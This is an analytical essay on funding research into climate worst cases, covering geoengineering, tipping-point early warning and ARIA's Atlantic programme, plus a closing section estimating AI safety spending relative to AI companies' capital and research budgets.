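Solar geoengineering funding rose elevenfold by SRM360's count, from $19.1 million in 2011–2015 to $214 million in 2021–2025. Climate finance roughly doubled between 2020 and 2025, but neither the timing nor the sources of the money fit well with the idea that larger climate budgets brought in the geoengineering funding.

Climate finance grew fastest in 2021, by 30%, and slowest in 2025, by about 2.5%. Solar geoengineering funding surged in 2025, mainly because Stardust Solutions raised $60 million. The $75 million Stardust has raised in total accounts for 38% of the increase in geoengineering funding between the two periods, and without it funding would have risen about sevenfold. The surge may be a delayed response to the earlier growth in climate finance, but a simpler explanation is that a few investors saw a chance to sell a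 technology to governments.

Most of the other large funders are not mainstream climate funders either. By the end of 2025, the Simons Foundation, which mainly supports mathematics and basic science, had spent about $21 million on the field. Coefficient Giving, which looks for neglected causes of many kinds, had spent about $16 million. The UK's largest contribution comes from ARIA, an agency that funds high-risk research in general. Quadrature Climate Foundation, which had spent about $15 million, is the main exception because it also funds a lot of conventional climate work.

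A few decisions by unusual funders therefore explain more of the rise than the size of climate budgets does. Mainstream climate spending may still have helped indirectly by paying for the science that made these funders worry about warming. But worsening climate change could also have raised both kinds of spending without one causing the other. SRM360 attributes the growing interest in solar geoengineering to the worsening climate.

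### Whether energy research displaced other research

Economists have studied crowding out more carefully in energy research. In *Where does energy R&D come from?*, Popp and Newell (2012) found that extra energy research did not draw money away from industries that do no energy research. Within companies, more patents on alternative energy did lead to fewer patents of other kinds. They concluded that companies were moving towards more profitable research, not running short of money.

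Popp and Newell describe their methods in an earlier working paper, *Where Does Energy R&D Come From?* (2009). The paper explains that some climate-economy models assume a fixed supply of researchers, so new energy research displaces an equal amount of other research. Other models assume no displacement, and in these, climate policy benefits much more from new inventions.

Popp and Newell tested which assumption was closer to the truth using US survey data on company-funded research in 16 industries from 1983 to 1997. For seven industries, their data went back to 1973 and covered the energy crises of that decade, when energy research was at its highest. Industries that did little energy research did not cut their own research when energy research rose elsewhere. The results were ambiguous for industries that did a lot of energy research, such as oil refining.

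Companies rarely publish research budgets by topic, so Popp and Newell counted patents to study individual firms. Among 31 firms working on alternative energy, each extra energy patent went with roughly one fewer patent of another kind, which would mean complete displacement. That estimate is shaky because it was statistically significant in only one of their six main versions, and the variables they used to separate cause from effect were weak. They found no clear displacement among 13 firms in the car industry, but that sample was small.

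They also found that in years when alternative energy made up a larger share of 12 oil refiners' patents, refining usually made up a smaller share, with a correlation of −0.70. Part of this is automatic, because shares of a total cannot all rise at once. Still, the pattern suggests that some of the displaced research would have helped produce more fossil fuel, so a government trying to cut emissions would have little reason to regret losing it.

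Popp and Newell attribute the displacement to companies' pursuit of profit. Tail research offers almost no profit, so their results for individual firms transfer poorly to science agencies. Two studies they cite are more relevant. One found little evidence that US federal spending on energy research displaced other research. The other surveyed Austrian firms and found that most had cancelled or postponed other projects to do the environmental research that new pollution rules required. Displacement may therefore be most likely when demand for research jumps suddenly and organisations have no time to hire.

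Energy research can evidently grow without reducing other research, so a large mitigation research budget does not by itself explain why research on tail risks is small. The two could still compete within a particular agency or laboratory.

### How funders divide climate research money

Most of the Climate Endgame agenda concerns famine, conflict and fragile governments, so it needs social scientists as well as climate modellers. In *The misallocation of climate research funding*, Overland and Sovacool found that funders strongly favour natural science. They searched 4.3 million grants, worth $1.3 trillion, from 333 funders worldwide. Between 1990 and 2018, climate change received 2.4% to 4.6% of research funding, depending on the search keywords. About $40 billion of this went to the natural and technical sciences, and about $4.6 billion to the social sciences and humanities.

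The gap arose because funders supported many more projects in natural science. Expensive equipment doesn't explain it, since the average social science project was slightly larger than the average natural science one. Overland and Sovacool argue that the number of researchers in a field is partly a result of past funding, so a small field may stay small because it has too few people to apply for grants.

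Overland and Sovacool's data do not show that natural science crowded out social science. Hardly any social scientists studied climate change before 1990, so both kinds of research grew together, and that pattern cannot settle whether one held back the other. The data also cover only competitive grants, and leave out the core funding that pays for much research in China, France and Germany. Overland and Sovacool put funding for social science on cutting emissions at $393 million, or 5.21% of climate research funding, which looks like an error because $393 million is less than 1% of the $44.6 billion they report.

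Their keywords do not separate tail research from other climate research. *The Dynamics of Global Public Research Funding on Climate Change, Energy, Transport* (2023), a smaller University of Sussex study, comes closer by measuring funding for solar geoengineering. From a sample of 1,000 projects worth more than $2.2 billion, it estimates that techniques such as stratospheric aerosol injection received less than 0.2% of climate research funding over 30 years. Large climate research budgets evidently did not bring in much solar geoengineering research on their own, but this does not show that they crowded it out, because funders may simply not have wanted it.

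### A reserved share for ethics in genome research

Funders can make a large programme pay for research on its own risks by reserving part of the budget. In October 1988, James Watson, the first director of the Human Genome Project at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), announced that part of its budget would go to research on the ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI) of genetics. The share started at 3% and reached 5% in 1991, and Congress made 5% the legal minimum in 1993 (Dolan, Lee and Cho, 2022, *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research*). The Department of Energy, the NIH's partner in the project, reserved 3% after Senator Al Gore pressed one of its officials at a hearing.

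The rule automatically raised ethics funding as the science budget grew, from $1.57 million in fiscal year 1990 to $23.53 million in 2023 (ELSIhub, *Connecting with the Ethical, Legal & Social Implications (ELSI) Research Program*, 2024). Much of the work was probably new as well, since Dolan and colleagues say there was almost no earlier literature on how to think about the social effects of a new technology. But a reserved share can bring people into one subject by taking them from another, and some scholars at the time feared that the money would draw ethicists away from other pressing problems in medicine.

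The programme did produce useful work. Dolan and colleagues credit it with improving consent forms for genetic studies and helping to bring about the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008, which restricts how employers and health insurers use Americans' genetic data. Its research also contributed to a report that was part of the evidence when the Supreme Court ruled against a company's gene patents.

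It is harder to say how much of this would have happened anyway. NHGRI, the NIH institute that runs the programme, says some early projects did little more than identify issues and start discussions. According to the abstract of a later research grant, listed on Grantome, nobody had systematically assessed the programme's effect on policy. Dolan and colleagues are also not neutral, since the programme funds a centre where some of them work.

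The programme's independence caused more trouble than its funding. In 1996 Francis Collins, Watson's successor, vetoed a planned book on behavioural genetics. Lori Andrews, who led the working group that advised the programme, resigned and accused the institute of interfering. She also reported that Watson had once said he wanted a group that would "talk and talk and never get anything done". Her temporary replacement, Troy Duster, asked why 95% of the money should go to mapping genes and only 5% to studying the consequences, and suggested an even split.

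An official review that year, NHGRI's *Report on the Joint NIH/DOE Committee*, found that the working group had made important contributions but that its task was too broad. The reviewers also heard serious concerns about the group's resources and independence. They wanted the research to stay inside the genome project, close to the science, and a separate committee higher up in government to develop policy.

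A climate agency could copy this arrangement by reserving 5% of its research budget for extremes and letting outsiders choose the projects. Managers who preferred other topics could not divert the money, but the amount would still rise and fall with the agency's total budget.

### Safety research in the US nanotechnology programme

The National Nanotechnology Initiative coordinates US government research on materials with parts a few billionths of a metre across. Some of these materials may be toxic, so agencies also study their risks to health and the environment. Each agency set its own budget and reported how much of it went to risk research, and the initiative did not set a fixed share for this work.

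Agencies overstated their spending on nanotechnology risk research. They reported $37.7 million for fiscal year 2006, or 3% of the $1.3 billion total. GAO, the federal government's auditor, checked 119 of the projects and found that 22 were not about the risks of nanotechnology. Many of those were about using it to clean up pollution or detect hazards. The 22 projects accounted for about a fifth of the money, so the true share was closer to 2.3%. The Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies' *Federal Nanotech Risk Research Plan Still Comes Up Short* also criticized the inflated figures and the lack of an overall strategy.

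Reported spending then rose to $90 million in 2010, about 5% of the total, according to GAO's *Nanotechnology* (2012). GAO still could not tell whether risk was the main subject of 18% of the projects it reviewed that year. The growth was probably real, because mislabelling on a similar scale in both years could not explain why reported spending more than doubled.

GAO's findings on the research's usefulness are mixed. Researchers studied materials already in use, such as the titanium dioxide particles in sunscreen, and agencies worked together extensively. Most outside experts and organisations that answered a GAO survey thought the government's 2011 research strategy was at least somewhat effective. But the strategy had no targets, timetable or adequate cost estimates, so nobody could tell whether $90 million was enough or how much progress it had produced. "Responsible development" is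 still one of the initiative's five budget categories in the National Science and Technology Council's *National Nanotechnology Initiative Supplement to the President's 2026 Budget* (2026).

Mislabelling would be even easier in climate science. An agency told to spend 5% on extremes could meet the target without paying for any new work by counting flood studies that already include a very hot scenario. A useful rule would have to define tail research narrowly and let independent auditors check a sample of projects. It should also set research goals, such as narrowing the estimate of how much meltwater the Atlantic circulation can absorb, so funders could judge the results as well as the spending.

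### US cuts as a test

Cuts to mainstream climate science could provide better evidence than years of growth about whether it crowds out research on worst cases or supports it. If worst-case research depends on mainstream work, it should shrink too, but if mainstream work has been crowding it out, it should hold steady or grow as researchers look for new subjects and funders.

It is too early to see the result, because Congress rejected most of the cuts proposed for fiscal year 2026 and had not settled the 2027 budget by early December 2026. SRM360 reports that the US government has spent about $26 million on solar geoengineering since 2007 and has committed less than $400,000 from 2026 onwards. This is weak evidence that tail research falls with mainstream spending, because American spending was always small, future commitments are incomplete, and hostility to the technology could also explain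 the drop. Australia has committed no new money to its reef programme's research on brightening clouds, and US budget cuts are unlikely to be the reason.

The House bill for 2027 would allow a better comparison if it became law, because it would cut NASA's Earth science budget by 38% but NOAA's research office by only 2%. Researchers could count each agency's grants for work on extreme warming and tipping points before and after the cuts. If NASA's grants for this work also fell by about 38% while NOAA's barely changed, that would suggest that research on worst cases rises and falls with other climate research. If NASA's fell much less, managers might be protecting the work, or it might depend less on the rest of the budget than people think. Political appointees could distort the results by singling out alarming subjects, as could scientists by removing the word "climate" from their applications.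 The Senate's more generous draft would be better for science but wouldn't allow this comparison.

Grant totals would also miss some of the damage. Losing the Ocean Observatories Initiative, the American network that Congress acted to save, would not have cut the budget of ARIA's early-warning programme, but it could have left the programme's researchers with less data.

Suppose a £10 million study of North Atlantic currents relies on free measurements from such a network. If the network closes and the team has to spend £4 million on its own instruments, only £6 million is left for the original research, even though the study still counts as £10 million of tail funding. Work on tipping points and extreme warming depends on shared instruments, and this dependence is a stronger reason to protect mainstream climate science than any of the funding trends. The argument applies less to Stardust,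 which raised its money from investors and can pay for much of its own laboratory work.

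## What more research on worst cases would be worth

Running an ocean monitoring network costs money every year, and the measurements are worth that money only if they might change what somebody does. The value of information is economists' term for the expected gain from deciding after learning something rather than before. Research is worth paying for only if it costs less than that gain. Suppose a town will build a five-metre sea wall whatever glaciologists find, because the site has no room for a higher one and nobody will consider moving. A better forecast of ice loss is worth nothing to that town, but it could be worth a great deal if the council might move its hospital uphill.

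### An invented warning system

Suppose an ocean current has a 5% chance of collapsing, and a collapse would cost the world $10 trillion. Governments can prepare by storing food and developing hardier crops. This costs $1 trillion and reduces the damage by $6 trillion if the current collapses. Without a warning, preparing saves an average of $300 billion (5% of $6 trillion), which is much less than it costs, so governments sensibly do nothing.

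A perfect warning would let them spend the $1 trillion only when a collapse was coming. They would gain $5 trillion in 5% of cases, or $250 billion on average. That is the most any warning system could be worth here, before subtracting its running costs.

Real warning systems miss some collapses and raise false alarms. Suppose one catches 70% of collapses but also gives a false alarm in 10% of cases where no collapse is coming. The chance of an alarm is then 13% (3.5% for correct alarms plus 9.5% for false ones). Preparing after every alarm costs an average of $130 billion and saves $210 billion, so the system is worth $80 billion. If the false alarm rate is 20%, preparing costs $225 billion, more than the $210 billion it saves. Governments would then do better to ignore the alarms, so the system would be worth nothing.

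Preparation costs a sixth of what it would save in a collapse, so acting on an alarm is justified only if the chance of collapse after the alarm is at least one in six.

| Collapses caught | False alarm rate | Chance of collapse after an alarm | Value of the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 100% | $250 billion |
| 50% | 3% | 47% | $97 billion |
| 70% | 10% | 27% | $80 billion |
| 90% | 20% | 19% | $35 billion |
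| 70% | 20% | 16% | nothing |

The system that misses half of all collapses is worth more than the one that misses a tenth, because it wastes less money on false alarms. A government that cared more about avoiding a collapse than about wasting money might still prefer the system that misses fewer. In the University of Augsburg's *Do early warning signals lead to better decisions*, Florian Diekert and colleagues found a similar conflict in a theoretical model. One alarm setting produces the largest economic gain and another reduces the risk most, and they recommend a setting between the two.

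Their model also shows how a warning system could backfire. People who hear no alarm reasonably conclude that they are safer, and may take more risks. In the invented example, silence from the 70% system lowers the estimated chance of collapse from 5% to 1.7%. If governments responded by letting emissions rise, they could be in more danger than if they had never built the system.

The value also depends on the odds of collapse, about which scientists disagree. The table values the warning system at $80 billion, but if the chance of collapse were 1%, most alarms would be false and the system would be worth nothing. If the chance were 20%, governments should prepare even without a warning, and the system would be worth $420 billion, mainly because it would show them when it was safe not to prepare. An alarm would also not be worth acting on if it came so late that preparing saved only $3 trillion.

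The $10 trillion figure is hypothetical but not absurd. A weaker Atlantic circulation, which economists until recently counted as a benefit, could cost several trillion euros by 2100, according to the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology's *Weaker Ocean Circulation Could Cost Trillions*.

### Published estimates

In *Early detection of changes in the North Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, Keller, Deutsch and colleagues (2007) concluded that a confident, early prediction of a threshold change in the circulation could be worth orders of magnitude more than an ocean observing system usually costs. But they left open how to build a system that could make such a prediction. Ship surveys done about once a decade might well miss the change because they are too infrequent and their errors are too large.

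Estimates of the value of research on ordinary warming run into trillions of dollars. Chris Hope, a climate-economy modeller at Cambridge, studied the transient climate response, which is the warming after 70 years if carbon dioxide rises by 1% a year. It is a better guide to warming over the next few decades than climate sensitivity. Halving the uncertainty about it in time to adjust emissions by 2020 would have been worth $10.3 trillion, and by 2030 would be worth $9.7 trillion, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *The value of climate change research* (2015). Hope acknowledges that the world gains this only if governments recalculate their emissions targets when the information arrives, and then meet them.

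Harding, Belaia and Keith (2022), in *The value of information about solar geoengineering*, made a similar calculation for how well that technique would reduce climate damage. Their model has a single planner who chooses emissions cuts, carbon removal and solar geoengineering for the whole world. They compared the planner's average result after learning the truth with the result of planning in ignorance:

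**value of perfect information = Σ pₛ × (consumption in state s with learning − consumption in state s without learning)**

Here *pₛ* is the probability of each state of the world, and consumption is the total from 2020 to 2200, discounted at 3% a year. Perfect knowledge in 2020 would have been worth $9.3 trillion. Reducing the uncertainty by a third by 2030 would be worth about $4.5 trillion, which Harding and colleagues say may be more than a thousand times the cost of a large research programme. Most of the gain comes from reducing climate damage, not from saving money on emissions cuts.

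Solar geoengineering works in all five modelled states, where it can remove between 45% and 99% of global climate damage. The model also assumes that the technique's direct harms, such as damage to the ozone layer, are already known. The $4.5 trillion estimate therefore excludes the possibility of discovering that the technique is too dangerous to use, which opponents consider the most likely finding. Including that possibility might well raise the value of research, provided the planner would abandon the technique after such a finding, but real governments and companies that had already invested in it might not.

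In the same model, some kinds of tail research can partly replace each other. Perfect knowledge of climate sensitivity is worth about $18 trillion if solar geoengineering is unavailable but only $6 trillion if it is available, because a planner who can cool the planet quickly has less need to know in advance how hot it will get.

Cooke, Wielicki and colleagues (2013), in *Value of Information for Climate Observing Systems*, assumed that society continues with business as usual until it is confident from measurements that a warning level has been passed, and then switches to lower emissions. Better instruments bring the switch forward. Later work by Wielicki and others puts the value of an advanced global observing system at $10 trillion, according to Scientia's *Knowing What We Face in an Uncertain Climate*. That looks too high now, because many governments adopted climate policies without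 waiting for such a signal, so we can no longer attribute all of the switch to better instruments.

All these figures estimate the value of knowledge, but none of them shows how many years of work or how much money it would take to halve the uncertainty. Scientists halved the width of the likely range for climate sensitivity, but it took more than forty years, and it is hard to name a government that reset its emissions targets as a result. If a $1 billion programme had a 1% chance of producing knowledge worth $4.5 trillion, and governments had a 10% chance of using it well, the programme's expected value would be $4.5 billion, which is a good return but a tiny fraction of the headline figure.

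### Whether people act on warnings

A post on the American Meteorological Society's blog distinguishes information people can act on from information they will act on. In *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, Hurlstone, White and Newell tested this with 750 people in groups of five. Each player received 40 tokens, worth 50 pence each, and could give some to a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund ended below a threshold, everyone lost 90% of what they had left.

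Some groups began with a threshold somewhere between 50 and 150 tokens. Halfway through, they learned that it was higher than they had expected, which stood for a tipping point being closer. One set of groups heard that it was between 135 and 165, and another that it was between 145 and 155. Both sets gave much more in the second half, but not enough:

| What players knew about the threshold | Groups that gave at least 150 tokens |
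|---|---|
| Exactly 150 from the start | 64% |
| Between 100 and 200 from the start | 28% |
| Halfway warning: between 135 and 165 | 28% |
| Halfway warning: between 145 and 155 | 36% |

With only 25 groups in each row, the difference between 28% and 36% is two groups and could easily be chance. An earlier experiment of theirs tested warnings that confirmed the expected threshold instead of moving it. A very precise warning more than doubled the groups' chance of success, but a less precise one had no effect. Oceanographers are far from the precision that worked. A 2022 study put the threshold for an Atlantic collapse between 1.4°C and 8°C of warming, according to Mother Jones' *Why Describing Climate Shifts as “Tipping Points” May Backfire*.

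The game is about preventing a disaster, which requires nearly everyone to contribute. Preparing for one is easier, because a single country can store grain or change its crops whether or not its neighbours do. An early warning is therefore more likely to justify its cost by helping countries prepare than by speeding up emissions cuts. Iceland already treats a possible collapse of the Atlantic circulation as a national security concern, and Finland is funding research on how a weaker circulation would affect the country, according to ARIA's *From signals to decisions* (2026).

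### ARIA's attempt in the North Atlantic

The British agency's £114 million programme is the most direct test of whether anyone can build such a system. Its researchers are watching for signs that the sinking of surface water in the subpolar gyre, south of Greenland, is stopping or weakening in a way that reinforces itself. They are also studying the Greenland ice sheet because its meltwater makes the gyre less salty, while a warmer ocean melts the ice faster.

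Sixteen of the 25 teams ARIA lists are developing or deploying instruments. One is turning seabed cables into sensors that could take readings at many depths across the ocean. Others want to measure ocean mixing with robotic floats, track meltwater under the ice by its faint seismic vibrations, and use cosmic rays to monitor the ice sheet's stability. The other nine teams work on models and detection methods.

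Cost was part of the design from the start. *Towards an early warning system for climate tipping points* (Bale and Bohndiek, 2024), the plan by the programme's two directors, scores each new sensor by dividing its performance by size × weight × power × cost. To qualify for field trials, a sensor has to score more than 100 times better than existing ones, with at least a tenfold improvement from lower cost. A sensor with the same size and performance as an existing one would just reach 100 times if it cost a tenth as much, weighed half as much and used a fifth of the power. Low cost matters because a network needs many sensors and will lose some to ice and storms.

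After 18 months, ARIA reports progress on instruments, ocean records and ice models, but no finding about how close the gyre is to tipping. Its main lesson, from talking to people in government, finance and fisheries, was that they needed to know which of their decisions depended on the risk and when it would be too late to make them. The second phase therefore has six parts: ocean observations, measurements of Greenland's meltwater, continuous estimates of the ocean's state, detection of warning signs, forecasts from a year to a decade or more ahead, and advice on possible responses. ARIA wants to try a first version of the system on a real decision in late 2027, before the working system due in 2030.

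The directors wrote in their plan that an early-warning system must avoid both false alarms and missed collapses. No real system can meet that standard, and judging by the invented example, none has to. A fishing fleet could respond to a weak warning by putting off buying new boats, which costs little, while a government would want much stronger evidence before redesigning its food supply. Several levels of alarm would suit these users better than one.

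### Doubts about predicting a collapse

Most statistical warning signs rely on critical slowing down, the tendency of a system near a tipping point to recover more slowly from disturbances. Let *r* be the share of a disturbance that remains a year later and *s*² the variance of the yearly shocks from weather. In the simplest model:

**variance of the current = s² ÷ (1 − r²)**

If *r*, the correlation between one year's value and the next, rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the variance becomes about four times as large, even though the weather has not changed. Researchers look for increases in both *r* and the variance.

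Studies that look for early warning signals of tipping in real climate data often find them. A review cited in Global Tipping Points' *Case studies of empirically measured EWS* (2023) covers 33 such studies. Twenty-two found signals, nine had mixed results and one found none. These results are weaker evidence than they appear, because researchers may be less likely to publish negative results and nobody yet knows whether most of these systems will tip.

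The Atlantic record, about 150 years of indirect evidence, also only marginally meets the conditions for an early warning, according to *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* (Ditlevsen, 2023). Researchers need a long stretch of data to detect a change in variance, and if the circulation is approaching its threshold quickly, it may tip before they have enough. A random shock could also make it tip early.

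van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra (2023), in *New Physics-Based Early Warning Signal shows AMOC is on Tipping Course*, produced a collapse in a leading climate model and found that the statistical signs depended on which years they analysed. They propose a physical sign instead, based on how much fresh water the circulation carries across the southern edge of the Atlantic. By this measure the real circulation is heading towards a tipping point. Shin, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Reconciled warning signals in observations and models imply approaching AMOC tipping point*, also see one approaching. But a government deciding whether to spend $1 trillion would need to know if it had ten years or two hundred.

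Some scientists doubt that anyone can give such a date. *Can we predict global climate tipping points* argues against attaching specific thresholds or dates to tipping points, because simple models reproduce the feedbacks that cause tipping but may miss others that stabilise the system. In *Managing the risks of climate thresholds*, Keller, Yohe and Schlesinger (2007) considered whether changes in the Atlantic circulation could be detected early enough to reduce the risk to a low level by reversing human influence on the climate. They thought this was likely to be feasible for a weakening but very difficult for a collapse. A warning that came too late for that could still leave time to prepare.

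The ARIA programme includes a sensible check on its own methods. Its VERIFY project will reconstruct abrupt changes from thousands of years ago, using seafloor mud, air bubbles in Greenland's ice and climate simulations, according to the University of Leeds' *Forecasting climate tipping points*. Researchers can then see whether their methods would have given a warning before those changes. They should also test the methods on long periods without tipping, because the usefulness of a warning depends on the false alarm rate.

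ARIA accepts that reliable warning may be impossible, but expects better observations and forecasts of the North Atlantic to be useful anyway. That is plausible for fisheries and for planning over the next decade.

### How much more money the field could use

More funding can add instruments within a few years, but it can't shorten the time needed to collect a long record. Baehr, Marotzke and Keller estimated that continuous measurements, with a plausible error for the existing Atlantic instruments, would take about 90 years to reveal a human-caused change with 95% reliability. Those measurements began in the 2000s, so they would reveal the change in about the 2090s. Surveys every 20 years would take about 120 years.

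More accurate instruments would shorten the wait. For a steady trend with independent yearly errors, the time needed is proportional to the error raised to the two-thirds power, so halving the error would cut a 90-year wait to about 57 years. Natural swings in the current could make the gain smaller. Measuring more of the system, including the meltwater that drives the change, may help more than measuring the current more accurately.

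The supply of researchers is another limit. The programme's original £81 million supported 27 teams, or about £600,000 per team a year. Spending ten times as much would require either about 270 teams of that size or much larger projects. The National Oceanography Centre's *NOC awarded £11m for climate tipping point early warning systems research* reports that the centre had a part in eight of the programme's projects, which suggests that the field relies heavily on a few institutions.

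Specialists can come from other fields. One team leader used to measure atmospheric turbulence for astronomy, and the two programme directors are medical physicists. Newcomers can design sensors fairly quickly, but they need experienced oceanographers to judge whether an odd reading from the gyre matters. The field could probably use two or three times its present funding within a few years, especially for the observing networks and medium-term forecasts that ARIA listed as gaps in its autumn 2026 call. A sudden tenfold increase would more likely produce instruments that too few people knew how to use.

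Steady funding may matter more than a large budget. Suppose funders paid $100 million a year for 30 years, about three times ARIA's yearly rate, for a system that might end up as valuable as the $80 billion one in the invented example. At a 3% discount rate, the payments are worth about $2 billion today and the benefit, arriving after 30 years, about $33 billion. The project would break even with a 6% chance of success, or 12% if governments would act on its warnings only half the time. Those are low requirements, but a five-year grant cannot meet them, because a gap of several years in the record could hide the change the instruments are meant to detect. ARIA is looking for partners and an institution to run the system after its funding ends.

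Any new funding should also support research on other tipping points. Keller, Yohe and Schlesinger warned in 2007 that the Atlantic circulation was getting much of the attention, though it was not clearly the most imminent or most dangerous threshold. They recommended ranking the possible thresholds by importance and studying many of them, including the disintegration of the West Antarctic ice sheet, which they thought would also be very difficult to detect in time.

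## What is spent on AI safety inside the AI sector

AI safety spending is money for work meant to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, such as a system escaping human control or helping someone make a biological weapon. Some of it goes to charities and universities as grants, and some goes to teams inside the companies that build AI. Only the grants are disclosed well enough to total. In 2026 they should come to about one dollar for every 400 that four large technology companies spend on data centres and other equipment.

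### Data centres and donations

Amazon plans about $220 billion of capital spending in 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (Fortune, October 2026). These plans total up to about $740 billion. The same four companies spent about $410 billion in 2025, according to *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026).

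The most complete list of safety funders is Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). Manifund, a website where donors fund projects in public, last updated it on 1 November.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1,000 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
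| Astralis Foundation | not known | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Seven smaller funders | $32 million | $138 million |
| **Total** | **$566 million** | **$1,852 million** |

Outside safety funding is therefore about 0.25% of the four companies' capital spending in 2026, up from 0.14% in 2025. Manifund's database of past grants lists $3.5 billion of AI safety funding going back to the 2000s, which is less than the four companies will spend in two days.

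The $740 billion is a rough measure of investment in AI. Amazon's share also pays for warehouses, and the total leaves out Chinese companies and AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a reading of the company's share prospectus, reports that Anthropic alone has promised to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power over the coming years. But much of that money will presumably rent data centres that the large companies are building, so adding it to their capital spending would count the same buildings twice.

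### How firm the safety total is

More than half of the expected total comes from Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker funded mostly by Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Its own figures roughly support Manifund's. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), Coefficient Giving reports committing $168 million to technical AI safety, security and training in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, its staff also expect to make about $1 billion of AI grants. That would equal what it gave to all causes in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026).

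So far, outsiders can trace about half of the billion dollars. The public grants database listed $287 million for 2026 by the autumn. Three large grants missing from it add at least $240 million, including $160 million for Resolution, Geoffrey Irving's new organisation for alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend). Coefficient committed $352 million in August alone, so the rest may not have been added to the database yet.

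Commitments can also cover more than one year of spending. Coefficient's $68 million for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, covers three years, and its grant of more than $70 million to the research group Redwood covers two. If Coefficient's grants last two years on average, its grantees will receive about $680 million in 2026, which is half of that year's commitments plus half of the previous year's. This would lower the overall share from 0.25% to 0.21%.

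The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is the least certain large entry. The foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, announced $40.5 million of grants in December 2025, but Fortune (2026) reports that these were for AI literacy, civic life and economic opportunity. In June 2026 the foundation was finalising more than $130 million for what it calls AI resilience, according to *Resilience in the age of AI* by Zaremba, the OpenAI co-founder who leads that programme. He lists four priorities: engineered pandemics, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models, and young people. By November the foundation had not published the list of grants. If model safety received a quarter of the $250 million, a strict count would be about $190 million lower.

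Several smaller entries are also on the high side. Macroscopic plans to give up to $100 million across all its causes, which include animal welfare. Astralis expected to raise about $100 million in 2026 but hopes to grant that much only in 2027. Longview aimed to move $200 million in 2026 but has since taken down the page that gave this target. A summer edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) estimated Longview's giving for the year at about $350 million by doubling its apparent giving in the first half, so the estimate for this one funder has already changed by $150 million. Some money is also counted twice, for instance when Coefficient gives to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that makes small grants of its own.

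Including other omitted items would raise the total. In October 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia promised computing time that it values at $250 million over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents. Manifund leaves this out, along with a $5 million fund from Mercor, a company that sells AI training data. *A genealogy of AI safety* counts $268 million of venture capital in safety start-ups, although those investors expect a return.

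Outside the companies, the largest gap in these figures is spending by government institutes. *A genealogy of AI safety* finds that government money overtook philanthropy in about 2023, because of spending by public bodies in Britain, Canada, Australia, the United States and the European Union. One of them is ARIA, the British agency that also pays for the Atlantic early-warning programme. If governments still matched private donors in 2026, their combined spending would be about $3.7 billion, or 0.5% of the four companies' capital spending. Governments seem unlikely to have kept pace with the steep rise in private giving. If they spent $200 million a year, the share would rise only to 0.28%.

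Public and private money are also hard to separate. The UK AI Security Institute runs an alignment research fund of more than £27 million, but the fund's backers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Schmidt Sciences, which is already in Manifund's table.

### A closer yardstick

Capital spending has the same problem as climate finance, because investors expect to get the money back, and money already spent on building a data centre can't be redirected to research grants. The money AI firms raise is somewhat closer to a budget that managers can allocate. Generative AI firms raised $217.7 billion in the first half of 2026, according to S&P Global (2026). Half a year of outside safety funding is about 0.4% of that.

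Research budgets are an even better comparison. Anthropic spent $9.74 billion on research and development in the first half of 2026, according to R&D World. At that rate it would spend $19.5 billion over the year, and outside safety funding from all the donors in the table would equal 9.5% of that. Safety looks much less neglected at 9.5% than at one dollar in 400, but including the research budgets of OpenAI, Google and other companies would lower the percentage.

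The outside total leaves out AI companies' own safety spending, which could be large. If Anthropic spent 5% of its research budget on safety, a percentage chosen only for illustration, that would be about $970 million a year, more than half of what all the outside funders expect to give. Including it would raise the total from 0.25% to 0.38% of capital spending. Zaremba writes that AI companies invest substantial resources in model safety, but he gives no figure.

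Even a company that wanted to publish a figure for its AI safety spending would have to decide what to include. Training a model to refuse requests for help with a cyberattack prevents harm and also makes the model easier to sell to a bank, so one company could count that work as safety and another could count it as product development.

### Counting papers and people

Finke (2026), in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, tried to estimate the share from what companies publish. Finke collected 59 posts from OpenAI's research blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index. Finke used an AI model to estimate from each title how likely the work was to be about safety, capabilities or something else, then fitted a curve to each company's share of safety publications over time.

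Finke was surprised to find that Anthropic's share fell steadily, even though it has the strongest reputation for safety, while OpenAI's share rose and DeepMind's rose slightly from a lower level. He concluded that Anthropic's reputation rests mostly on its output up to 2023, but acknowledged that its share may have fallen simply because its product teams started to publish more.

Commenters gave good reasons to doubt the ranking. One pointed out that Anthropic publishes much of its safety research on a separate alignment site, which Finke's program did not search, and listed more than a dozen missing posts. Another noted that DeepMind publishes a lot of general science, which makes safety look like a smaller part of its work. The same commenter thought public data could not answer the question, because companies keep secret most of their work on improving their best models.

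Secrecy can greatly distort the count. Suppose a company runs 20 safety projects and 80 projects to make its models more capable. If it publishes 15 of the safety projects and 10 of the capability projects, 60% of its publications are about safety, although only 20% of its projects are. If it later publishes 30 of the capability projects to attract customers, the safety share of its publications falls to 33% even though its research hasn't changed. A real decline in safety research could produce the same drop. Finke's method also gives a short blog post the same weight as a paper that took a team a year.

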